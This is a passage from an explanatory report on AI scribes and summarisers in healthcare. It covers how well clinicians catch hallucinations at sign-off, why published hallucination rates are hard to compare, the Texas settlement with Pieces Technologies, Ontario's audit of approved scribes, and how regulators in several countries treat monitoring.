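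Healthwatch also commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the text. Of the 2,795 people who had attended an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Some of those appointments will have had no scribe, but patients who do not know that AI drafted their letter have less reason to check it.

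### Can hospitals make review work better?

Supporters of sign-off can accept this evidence and still argue that hospitals should help clinicians review drafts. One way is to link each statement to its source, so that a doctor can check a doubtful sentence with a click. Aduvera's *Ambient Clinical Documentation for High-Fidelity Notes*, for example, advertises citations that connect each segment of a draft to the transcript. The link has to play the audio to expose a speech-recognition error such as the ten-minute facemask, because the transcript contains the same error.

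Clinicians seem to like such links. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a surgical team used AI summaries of 62 patients' charts, and 85% of their scores for citing the source documents were high. But 45% of their scores for completeness were negative, and a citation can only support something that is already in the summary. The scores also measure satisfaction, not whether clinicians caught errors. To find out whether links help them do that, researchers would have to give the same flawed drafts to one group with links and another without.

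Requiring attestation takes fewer resources. Northwestern required it, and radiologists' reports there were about as accurate with AI as without. But every radiologist who used the tool had to attest, so the study cannot show whether the requirement made anyone more careful.

Software can also highlight doubtful claims. This could help with hallucinations but do harm if clinicians then pay less attention to everything else. Suppose a clinician catches a third of all errors unaided. With highlighting, she corrects 90% of the errors that the software flags but only 10% of the ones it misses. If the software finds 90% of hallucinations, the share she removes rises from 33% to 82%:

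0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 10% = 82%

If the same software finds only 25% of omissions, close to the result for one of the systems that Fox and colleagues tested, the share she corrects falls slightly, from 33% to 30%:

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

The clinician's percentages are invented, and false alarms could make her ignore all the flags. A hospital would therefore need to test how often highlighting misses hallucinations and how often it flags correct text.

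Fox and colleagues offer a short checklist that needs no new software. They advise clinicians to look first at allergies and medications, examinations the visit could not have included, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. One scribe they tested replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer was inaudible. In a third example, the note listed an ECG as done when the patient still had to book it. Fox and colleagues based the checklist on errors in the drafts, but they did not test whether it helps clinicians find them.

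Raka and colleagues propose training with planted errors. After a simulated visit, trainees would correct a draft containing the errors, estimate how many they had caught, and compare the estimate with the true number. The exercise would show trainees where their checking is weak and give the hospital a detection rate for each type of error. But trainees would know they were being tested and might read more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic.

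### Comparing drafts with signed notes

To measure how well sign-off works in routine use, a hospital has to compare the recording, the AI draft and the signed note from the same visit. The main studies each cover only part of this for AI scribes:

| Study | Record of what people said | Draft | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, three AI scribes | Transcript | Yes | No |
| Taylor and colleagues, UC Davis | Physician's memory | Yes | Edit rate only |
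| Guo and colleagues, 200 edited notes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, dictation in 2016 | Audio | Yes | Yes |

Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the published evidence does not show whether clinicians catch errors in AI-generated notes. Fox and colleagues call a study of what reviewers catch "the obvious next step".

Zhou and colleagues' method would suit an AI scribe with few changes. A hospital would draw visits at random after the clinicians had signed the notes, so that nobody read more carefully because of the study. Reviewers would find the hallucinations in each draft by checking it against the audio, then look for the same statements in the signed note:

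share removed = 1 − (draft hallucinations still in the signed notes / hallucinations in the drafts)

They would also count any unsupported statements the clinician had added. Two reviewers should check each note, because each of Zhou and colleagues' annotators missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

If 11.5% of drafts were flawed, a sample of 400 visits would give reviewers about 46 flawed drafts to follow. If clinicians had fully corrected half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%, which would rule out both near-perfect review and no review at all. At 15 minutes per note, a single reviewer would need about 100 hours, plus a little time to check the signed versions. Measuring how often clinicians correct serious hallucinations would require a much larger study. At UC Davis's rate of 2.5%, a hospital would have to check about 1,840 notes to find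 46 drafts with a serious hallucination, which would take 460 hours, or 920 with a second reviewer.

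## Why published rates differ so widely

A hospital without the staff for such a study might look for a published hallucination rate instead. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) quotes rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for AI summaries of medical text. Some tools are worse than others, but the studies also count different things, such as sentences or clinicians who remember seeing a hallucination. An evaluation in Ontario, Canada, counted products and found that 9 out of 20 produced hallucinations.

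### The 1.47% figure

The lowest figure in that range, which O'Kane and colleagues also cite, comes from an unusually large manual check of AI-written notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Nearly all the consultations were mock GP appointments from a public dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. Two doctors, paid £5 a note, compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors called a hallucination major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

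One study found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) in AI-generated clinical notes, and 84 of them (44%) were major. Of all 191, 82 were made up, 56 negated a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

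The researchers all worked for Tortus AI and used the experiments to improve the instructions in the company's note-writing product. The 1.47% is therefore an average over many configurations, some of which they rejected. In Experiment 3 the notes contained nine hallucinations. The count rose to 54 in Experiment 5, where the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. It was three in Experiment 11, after several rounds of changes to the instructions. If the notes in all three experiments were of average length, the same model's rates were about 1.2%, 7.5% and 0.4% of sentences, an almost twentyfold range.

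The average also includes one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and another in which the model revised a note that already contained errors. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

### From sentences to notes

A clinician signs whole notes, so a hospital may want to know how many notes contain at least one hallucination. If each sentence has the same probability p of being false, and errors in different sentences are independent, the share of affected notes is:

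share of notes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of sentences in a note. At 1.47% per sentence, the length of the note makes a large difference:

| Sentences in the note | Chance of at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| 8 | 11% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 29 (the average in Asgari and colleagues' study) | 35% |
| 40 | 45% |

A tool with hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences could be as accurate as one with hallucinations in 11.5% of notes, the rate at UC Davis, if each note had about eight sentences.

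However, errors in the same note are probably not independent. If a scribe transcribes a drug name incorrectly, the wrong drug may appear in the history, the medication list and the plan. A noisy room or a badly designed template can also cause several errors in one note. When errors cluster like this, they affect fewer notes than the formula predicts. For example, at Asgari and colleagues' rate, 100 notes of 20 sentences would contain about 29 false sentences. If each affected note had three of them, only about 10% of the notes would be affected, compared with the formula's 26%.

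The study's data show some clustering. Experiment 5 had 54 hallucinations in only 25 notes, an average of more than two per note. Even if each of the other 137 hallucinations was in a separate note, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) could have been affected. The formula's 35% is close to that maximum, so the true share was probably lower.

Reporting the average number of errors per document avoids assuming that errors occur independently. *CuraView* favours this measure for clinical summaries and cites a comparison in which AI versions averaged 2.91 errors and physicians' versions averaged 1.82. But an average of one error per note could mean one error in every note or ten errors in one note out of ten, so a hospital also needs to know the share of notes that contain errors.

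### Two figures from the Gold Coast trial

Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia gave 100 outpatient clinicians access to an AI scribe for 16 weeks in 2024, and they used it in 7,499 consultations. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of clinicians surveyed said they had seen hallucinations, yet the scribe's notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination in a structured review.

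The 47% is a share of the 43 clinicians who answered the survey, or about 20 people. They described medications, drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. A fifth of them said hallucinations were frequent.

The share of clinicians who notice at least one hallucination depends heavily on how many notes each one has seen. Participants in the trial averaged 75 consultations with the scribe. The formula, applied to notes instead of sentences, gives a 47% chance that a clinician who notices a hallucination in one note out of 119 will notice at least one in 75 notes. A longer trial would have produced a higher percentage with the same software.

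The 47% figure is surprisingly low given how many notes each clinician received. The median clinician used the scribe twice a week, or for about 32 notes over the trial. If 11.5% of notes had contained a hallucination, as at UC Davis, that clinician would have had a 98% chance of receiving at least one. The Gold Coast scribe may have been more accurate, or some clinicians may have overlooked its errors or not thought of them as hallucinations.

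Lyrebird Health, which sells a scribe, suggests in *GCHHS Implementation Lessons* (2026) that the survey figure may be too high, because clinicians who had seen a hallucination were more likely to respond. It also notes that clinicians may use "hallucination" for anything that does not match their memory of the visit.

The 4.83 average comes from only 18 notes. Before the trial, the scribe ran silently in five clinics, and a senior clinician on the project team scored its notes with the help of the scribe's own transcript. The notes lost three points in total. If the reviewer gave whole-number scores, between one and three notes (6% to 17%) scored below 5. One note in six could therefore contain a hallucination despite the near-perfect average.

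The two figures also cover different periods. Most clinicians got the scribe only after the 18-note review, and the researchers suspect that some hallucinations arose when clinicians used poorly worded instructions to customise their notes.

Across 21 pairs of scribe drafts and final notes, roughly 58% of the wording matched, as measured by ROUGE, a score of how many words two texts share. The abstract reports this as 58% of scribe outputs "accepted without modification", which is easy to misread as meaning that clinicians left 58% of the notes unedited.

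### The Mount Sinai preprint

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on a summary tool built into Epic's record system at a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the hallucination rate as 11.79%. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists Girish Nadkarni, a co-author of the preprint, as chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York.

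The researchers' software split 671 summaries into 40,452 short claims, about 60 per summary, and flagged 11.79% of the claims, an average of about seven per summary. This rate is almost identical to the 11.5% at UC Davis, but its unit is much smaller. If the flags were spread independently, practically every summary would have at least one. A reader who took 12% to be the share of summaries with an error would greatly underestimate how much clinicians have to correct.

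The 11.79% is also based on flags raised by software. The researchers developed the detector on 30 other summaries and validated it on only five, where it disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 claims. If it erred at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all its mistakes were false alarms, to about 15%, if all were misses. Five summaries are very few, and other detectors have done far worse. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only about half of the claims flagged by the detector were real hallucinations.

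The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. But Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same tool, as a summary of recent data. Such a tool may omit very little from the past few days, even though it omits nearly everything in the whole record.

The summaries also varied from one run to the next. When the tool regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. An audit of one version might therefore miss an error that the clinician sees in another.

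### The main figures side by side

Rates can differ greatly even when studies use the same unit, such as the percentage of summaries with a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. TechTarget reported that 11 hospital physicians at Stanford tried a summary tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. According to epocrates, they gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and reported made-up content in 2%.

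| Study | Result | Unit of count | Checked against | Rater | Tool and setting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | 1.4% | Audio clips of about ten seconds | Audio | Researchers | Whisper, research interviews | Spring 2023 |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentences in notes | Transcript | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | Mostly GPT-4, mock GP visits | Published 2025, using a 2023 model |
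| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% | Draft notes | Physician's memory | The same physician | Scribe at UC Davis, mostly primary care | July–August 2024 |
| Gold Coast survey | 47% | Clinicians who replied | Clinician's memory | The same clinician | Scribe, outpatient clinics | July–December 2024 |
| Gold Coast review | 4.83 out of 5 | Average score of 18 notes | Scribe's transcript | One clinician on the project team | Same scribe, before the trial | 2024 |
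| Kornblith | 42% | Summaries | Visit record | Study reviewers | GPT-4, emergency visits | Visits from 2012–2023 |
| Stanford pilot | 2% | Summaries with feedback | Record and physician's knowledge | Physician using the draft | Gemini 2.5 Pro, hospital stays | 2025 or later |
| Mount Sinai preprint | 11.79% | Short claims | Patient's record | Software | Epic summary tool, seven hospitals | Posted August 2026 |

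No two rows match in every column, so readers cannot use these figures to rank one tool above another. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources but did not combine their results because those studies also differed in design, setting, outcome measures and definitions of hallucination.

Comparisons within one study are much safer. Asgari and colleagues could tell that Experiment 5 was worse than Experiment 3 because the method of review and the type of consultation stayed the same. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* goes further. Two scribes recorded the same visits at the same time, so differences between their notes could not come from one having easier patients. In these visits, sixteen specialists saw actors playing patients at a Veterans Health Administration simulation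 centre, sometimes with interruptions or a translator in the room.

### How the definition changes the rate

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, from the scribe company Augnito, the hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the AI judge accepted reasonable clinical inferences. Human annotators, who checked notes from the same 100 consultations, found a rate of 10.4%, close to the lenient judge's.

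The lenient judge also accepts stock phrases such as "in no acute distress" if vital signs are normal, even though nobody on the recording described how the patient looked. A reviewer concerned about invented examinations might well object. The definition may not explain the whole drop, because the lenient judge also had medical reference material and searched every section for evidence.

The Stanford figure also depends on how hallucination is defined. Physicians reported made-up content in 2% of the summaries and factual mistakes in 20%. The record does not support a wrong date or dose either, so another team might have called many of these mistakes hallucinations. If all of them counted, the rate would be between 20% and 22%, depending on how many summaries had both problems.

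A true statement can count as an error if it is missing from the source used to check it. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays. Physicians' summaries were as likely as the AI's to contain hallucination-type errors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*. One possible reason is that the physicians knew things missing from the record, as in the VeriFact test.

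### Severity, omissions and self-rating

Counting only serious errors lowers every figure. In Asgari and colleagues' study, major hallucinations affected 0.65% of sentences, less than half the overall rate. The drop is steeper in the Kornblith study, where only three errors scored 4 or more on a seven-point scale of potential harm. Even if all three were hallucinations in different summaries, the share of summaries with a hallucination would fall from 42% to 3%. Neither threshold is wrong, but a vendor that reports only major errors will look far better than one that reports all errors.

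Omissions are harder to compare. Asgari and colleagues found 1,712 omissions and 191 hallucinations, or about nine omissions for every hallucination. Their omission rate of 3.45% is only a little over twice their hallucination rate of 1.47% because omissions were counted as a share of transcript sentences and hallucinations as a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

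The same problem affects severity. Only 16.7% of omissions were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations in total. A clinician was therefore more than three times as likely to need to restore something important as to delete something dangerous. A hospital that chose a scribe by its hallucination rate alone could get one that makes few false statements because it writes very little.

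Raters also differ in how thoroughly they check for errors. In a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI summary, according to Medical Device Network's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. Almost every summary contained at least one hallucination, MDedge reported. Physicians at UC Davis rated their own drafts on a form that took a median of 38 seconds, and a busy physician will miss errors that a 92-minute search would find. The Mendel study also used older models and whole patient records, which are longer and harder to summarise than one visit, so thoroughness cannot explain all of the difference in rates.

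Physicians who miss an error when rating their own drafts probably also miss it at sign-off. A low self-rated error rate may therefore reflect either good drafts or inattentive reading.

### What a comparable report would state

Readers could compare rates, or at least see why they cannot, if every report stated a few basic facts:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Definition of a hallucination, with borderline examples | Accepting inferences can cut the rate by three-quarters |
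| Number of notes affected, number of false statements and average length of a note | Readers can convert between units without assuming independence |
| Whether reviewers checked drafts or signed notes | Sign-off removes some errors |
| The source they used: audio, transcript or record | A transcript hides speech-recognition errors |
| Who reviewed the notes and how often they agreed, or an AI judge's measured error rates | Raters differ in knowledge, time and strictness |
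| Results at each level of severity, with omissions counted separately | A single total can hide the most dangerous errors |
| Product, model version, templates, specialties and dates | Any of these can change the rate |
| How the hospital chose the notes, from how many, and the confidence interval | A small or self-selected sample may mislead |

A hospital can report its hallucination rate in a short paragraph with enough detail for readers to compare it with rates from other studies. In an invented example, two clinicians checked 400 drafts against the audio, drawn at random from the 21,300 that version 3.2 of the hospital's AI scribe produced in March. They found 61 false statements in 46 drafts, or 11.5% of the drafts checked (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 15.0%), and ten drafts had a serious false statement. The drafts averaged 24 sentences, so readers can calculate that there were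 about 0.64 false statements per 100 sentences.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 studies of AI medical summaries and found that 98% cited no reporting standard. They then produced a 24-item checklist with a panel of 11 specialists, who had to agree unanimously. Under the checklist, researchers should publish their instructions to the model, explain how they detected hallucinations, justify the sample size and have at least two independent experts review the output. If they used an AI judge, they should report its version and how closely it agreed with people. The item on checking outputs does not specify what unit to count, so two studies could follow the checklist and still publish rates that cannot be compared.

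A newer checklist, REDI-ADS, is specific to AI scribes. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the checklist's developers reviewed 52 studies for *The Lancet Digital Health* and found few formal accuracy audits and almost no grading of harm in routine use. The first of the checklist's two tiers calls for technical testing and an explicit classification of errors before deployment, and the second calls for long-term safety monitoring.

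Other groups have standardised how notes are scored. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) offers a tested form for rating AI summaries of patient records. A shared form makes reviewers' scores more consistent, but an average score, such as the Gold Coast's 4.83, is hard to turn into a rate. CHAI's framework comes closer because it defines measures that hospitals can track after deployment, but its use is voluntary. No regulator appears to have adopted a common format for hallucination rates, so vendors and hospitals can still choose the unit that makes their figure look smallest.

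## Who must measure, and who may see the result

Vendors hold the best data on their tools' errors and have the strongest reason to present it favourably. Hospitals can measure errors themselves, but by then they have usually paid for the tool and announced its benefits. Public authorities in Texas and Ontario have each examined accuracy results that a vendor or buyer would otherwise have kept private.

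### An advertised rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital stays inside the electronic record. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries and that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is also 0.001%.

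In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. The state acted under its consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, so it did not have to prove that the software was a medical device.

The advertised figure, as the state quoted it, has no unit. Pieces' 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe hallucinations if the company counted by summary, but up to 1,080 if it counted by sentence and each summary had 20 sentences. At UC Davis, physicians found a hallucination at severity 4 or 5 in about 2,500 of every 100,000 draft notes. They were reviewing a different kind of tool and used a different severity scale, but a claimed rate thousands of times lower still needs unusually good evidence.

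Such evidence would take a lot of labor to gather. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of severe hallucinations was below 1 per 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries and find none, by the 3/n rule. At 15 minutes each, that is 75,000 hours, or more than 40 years for one reviewer. Software could do the first pass, but even an AI judge with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 100 of every 100,000 clean summaries, and people would still have to look for the errors it missed.

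Pieces and the state settled through an "assurance of voluntary compliance", filed in a Texas district court in late August 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The settlement requires Pieces to define any accuracy metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. In its marketing, Pieces must also disclose known risks of error, according to State AG Report.

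The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement includes none, according to the National Law Review. The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state can rescind it after one year on request. The company "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it stated its hallucination rate accurately.

The disclosure terms are sensible because a hospital that knows the definition and method behind a figure can judge it for itself. But they bind only one company, which must explain a metric only if it advertises one. If a competitor publishes no rate, a consumer protection office has no figure to challenge. If other states only copied Texas, some vendors might decide it is safest to stop quoting rates.

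### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Ontario's government tested AI scribes before recommending them to doctors, but the public learned the results only through an audit. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, created a list of approved vendors that clinicians could buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026, reviewed how the agency chose the vendors.

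Vendors first attested that their products met a set of requirements, and those that did were then scored out of 530 points. As part of this stage, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor ran them through its scribe and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health bodies checked for accuracy and completeness.

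All 20 vendors that won approval had submitted at least one inaccurate note:

| Problem in the notes | Approved products |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 9 (45%) |
| A different drug from the one prescribed | 12 (60%) |
| Key details of mental health issues missing in at least one test | 17 (85%) |
| The same details wholly or partly missing in both tests | 6 (30%) |

The hallucinations included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned, as well as the statement "no masses found".

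The 45% is a share of products, so it can't be compared directly with a share of notes. Each of the nine products wrote two notes, at least one of which contained a hallucination, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes were affected, or 22.5% to 45%. That is well above the 11.5% at UC Davis, but two scripted consultations are weak evidence about ordinary practice, and the recordings may have been harder than most visits.

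Two notes are too few to show that a product rarely hallucinates. A scribe that hallucinated in 11.5% of its notes would have a 78% chance of producing two clean ones, so the 11 products without hallucinations may have been no better than average. The published findings do not name the nine products that hallucinated, so a doctor who bought a scribe from the list cannot tell whether it was one of them.

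The vendors also produced their notes without the evaluators watching. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditors point out that a vendor could have processed each recording several times. If a scribe hallucinated in a quarter of its runs, independently each time, a vendor that ran a recording three times and submitted the cleanest note would submit a hallucination less than 2% of the time. The scribes may therefore perform worse than the table suggests.

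Accuracy hardly affected who won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Vendors needed 371 points, with no minimum on any single criterion. Approved vendors scored 405 points on average, including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with those scores could have received zero for accuracy and still passed with 393.

The auditors made five recommendations about scribes and procurement. Supply Ontario rejected one part and gave qualified answers to others:

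| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight in scoring | Disagreed; it considers the current weights appropriate |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agreed, "to ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized" |
| Make clinicians confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note | Agreed to work out with vendors whether this is feasible |
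| Obtain outside security reports every year | Agreed, and already in current scribe contracts |
| Require evidence of bias testing | Agreed |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed to consider them |

None of the recommendations explicitly includes retesting accuracy after purchase. The yearly reports concern data security. A vendor on the list could replace its model the week after approval, and Ontario would have no measurement of the new model's errors unless a clinic made one.

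### The reply that the tools were already old

Critics of the audit said it described outdated software. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said it was "not news" that "2024-era scribes hallucinated", and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He also objected that the auditors had examined a past purchase rather than current use.

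The period the findings cover is slightly unclear. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the record of a meeting where Auditor General Shelley Spence presented them, says they apply to tools in use through summer 2025. But the errors were found during procurement, and the vendor list took effect in April 2025, so the notes were probably at least a year old when the audit was published.

Falk is right that the results cannot describe the scribes on sale in 2026, but his objection is also a reason to test repeatedly. If a product changes so quickly that a year-old measurement is worthless, the approval based on that measurement is out of date too. Falk himself thinks the newer scribes "probably still" hallucinate, but neither the audit nor its critics could supply a figure for how often.

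Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use AI scribes, think headlines about hallucinations obscured the more important finding that Supply Ontario relied on what vendors said about themselves. They write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that doctors had been told approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. They want Supply Ontario or a third party to verify vendors' claims.

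Independent testing alone was not enough in Ontario, however. The evaluators did not work for the vendors, and they found the errors, but Supply Ontario approved the products despite having the evaluators' comments. If it had published those comments beside each product's name, doctors could have compared scribes before buying, and vendors would have had a reason to fix the errors.

A later national programme improved on part of this. Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded body, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a year's licence for a scribe, and its advisers watched vendors demonstrate their products live. At the C.D. Howe meeting, Krista Balenko of Infoway said the programme had supported more than 11.5 million patient visits, about 1.2 million a month. An independent evaluation found that roughly 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable and about 80% reported a significantly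 lower mental load. Those figures measure satisfaction and workload, not hallucinations. A programme of that size could measure hallucinations with two or three full-time reviewers for the whole country. They would check the 1,470 notes a month needed to reveal a rise from 11.5% to 15%, which is about one visit in 800.

### What the law requires

Most jurisdictions tie monitoring duties to medical devices, but most AI scribes are not sold as medical devices. A participant in the C.D. Howe meeting noted that scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's device rules. The situation is similar in several other jurisdictions.

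In 2016, the US Congress excluded some health software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for administrative support and certain electronic patient records. The records exclusion does not cover software that interprets a record to diagnose or treat a patient. Congress wrote these exclusions before language models could draft a clinical note, and it is debatable whether they cover an AI scribe that condenses a conversation into an assessment and plan.

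On 30 September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked which measures organisations track, how they detect drift and what prompts them to act, and it took comments until 1 December. These are the right questions to ask about an AI scribe, but the request concerned devices and created no duties. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, widening the range of products it does not actively regulate.

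US hospitals also answer to accreditors. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits thousands of US healthcare organisations, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI on the responsible use of AI tools, whether or not the FDA regulates them. The guidance advises hospitals to monitor quality after deployment. It favours private learning over public comparison, and advises hospitals to report safety events confidentially, for example through a patient safety organisation.

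The European Union's medical device regulation requires every device manufacturer to collect and analyse safety data throughout the product's life and to report serious incidents. Manufacturers of software in class IIa or above must also write periodic safety reports, while those with class I software have a lighter reporting duty. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, but a tool that only documents what people said may not be a device.

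The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 these do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The original start date for such devices was August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. A medical device counts as high-risk under the Act only if an outside body must assess it before sale, which excludes most class I products.

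Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, advised in 2025 that a scribe which only transcribes or translates is not a medical device. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis or treatment the clinician did not state is a device and must be on the national register before it is sold. A hallucination could complicate this distinction, because a scribe that invents a blood test has in a sense proposed one. The British regulator's July guidance avoids that difficulty by relying on what the manufacturer intends.

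None of these rules appears to oblige anyone to publish a hallucination rate for an ordinary scribe.

### Self-certified suppliers and independent hospitals in England

Suppliers of AI scribes certify themselves for NHS England's national registry, so a listing shows that a company has declared its compliance with NHS standards. NHS England expects hospitals to audit their notes and gather their own monitoring data.

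The Ontario auditors cited England as a good example because NHS England required AI scribes to have class I registration at the time. But manufacturers assign that status to their own products. The company behind the scribe TORTUS did so, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. The MHRA's July guidance superseded the requirement two months after the audit.

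The hospital has a harder task than the supplier and depends on the supplier's system, which controls the recording, the unedited draft and the model version. At UC Davis, the vendor could supply editing data for only about one note in eight. A trust that signs a contract without securing access to this material may later lack the data it needs to meet its duty to monitor.

Even if all trusts followed the advice, they could not compare their figures without a shared definition and unit of count. A small trust would also have to spend as many hours on its audit as a large one.

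Some suppliers do run audits. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx said the company reviews a random sample of notes every month for accuracy and safety, and feeds every issue back into the product. A good audit requires random monthly sampling, but Raghuvanshi gave no sample size, definition or result, so a trust that buys the scribe can learn from the statement only that Accurx has audit results.

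### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up, published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Several would determine who measures and who sees the result, at least for medical devices.

MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main proposals. New AI models would begin under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by showing that they perform safely in real use. Monitoring would continue throughout a device's working life. The public would be able to look up the safety of a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents, much as they can already look up reports of a medicine's side effects. The regulator would gain stronger enforcement powers, which HTN says could include fines.

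A public list of incidents would be useful, but like other spontaneous reports, it could not give a rate. To compare products fairly, readers would also need the number of notes each one drafted and the results of audits.

The Commission also wants to divide responsibility more clearly. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would set out what each must do to control risks after deployment, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of it (quoted in HTN). Providers would get tools for judging whether they are ready to use AI safely. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the Commission, thinks the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

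As things stand, most of these recommendations would not apply to an ordinary AI scribe, because those on staged authorisation, continuous monitoring and public safety information concern AI-enabled medical devices. The Commission's remit was wider, and its advice on contracts, governance and readiness could help a hospital with any AI tool. But a contract binds only its two parties, and the results usually stay between them.

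Which AI products count as medical devices may change, since the Commission's first recommendation covers both that question and how to classify them. According to HTN, the Commission found that letting manufacturers declare their own products class I has left a limited understanding of many products' risks and benefits, and that some may need more oversight before use. The medical technology trade body ABHI had already told the MHRA that scribes illustrate the problem, because they influence records and decisions while the criteria for device status "remain contested".

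The government has accepted all the recommendations, and Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices, and it will consult on classification in 2027. A plan for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027. Until the MHRA finishes that consultation, hospitals cannot know whether a future duty to monitor scribes will fall on the manufacturer or stay with the hospital.

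### The case for private measurement

Cost is the most practical reason to leave measurement with vendors and hospitals. An outside body would have to obtain recordings, protect them and pay clinicians to review them. A vendor already has the drafts and version numbers, and can test a change before releasing it. Heavy obligations could also push small companies out of the market, or doctors towards consumer chatbots that nobody monitors. Falk warned of such "unmanaged grey usage" in Canada. In Britain, techUK has cautioned against classifying too much low-risk AI as a medical device.

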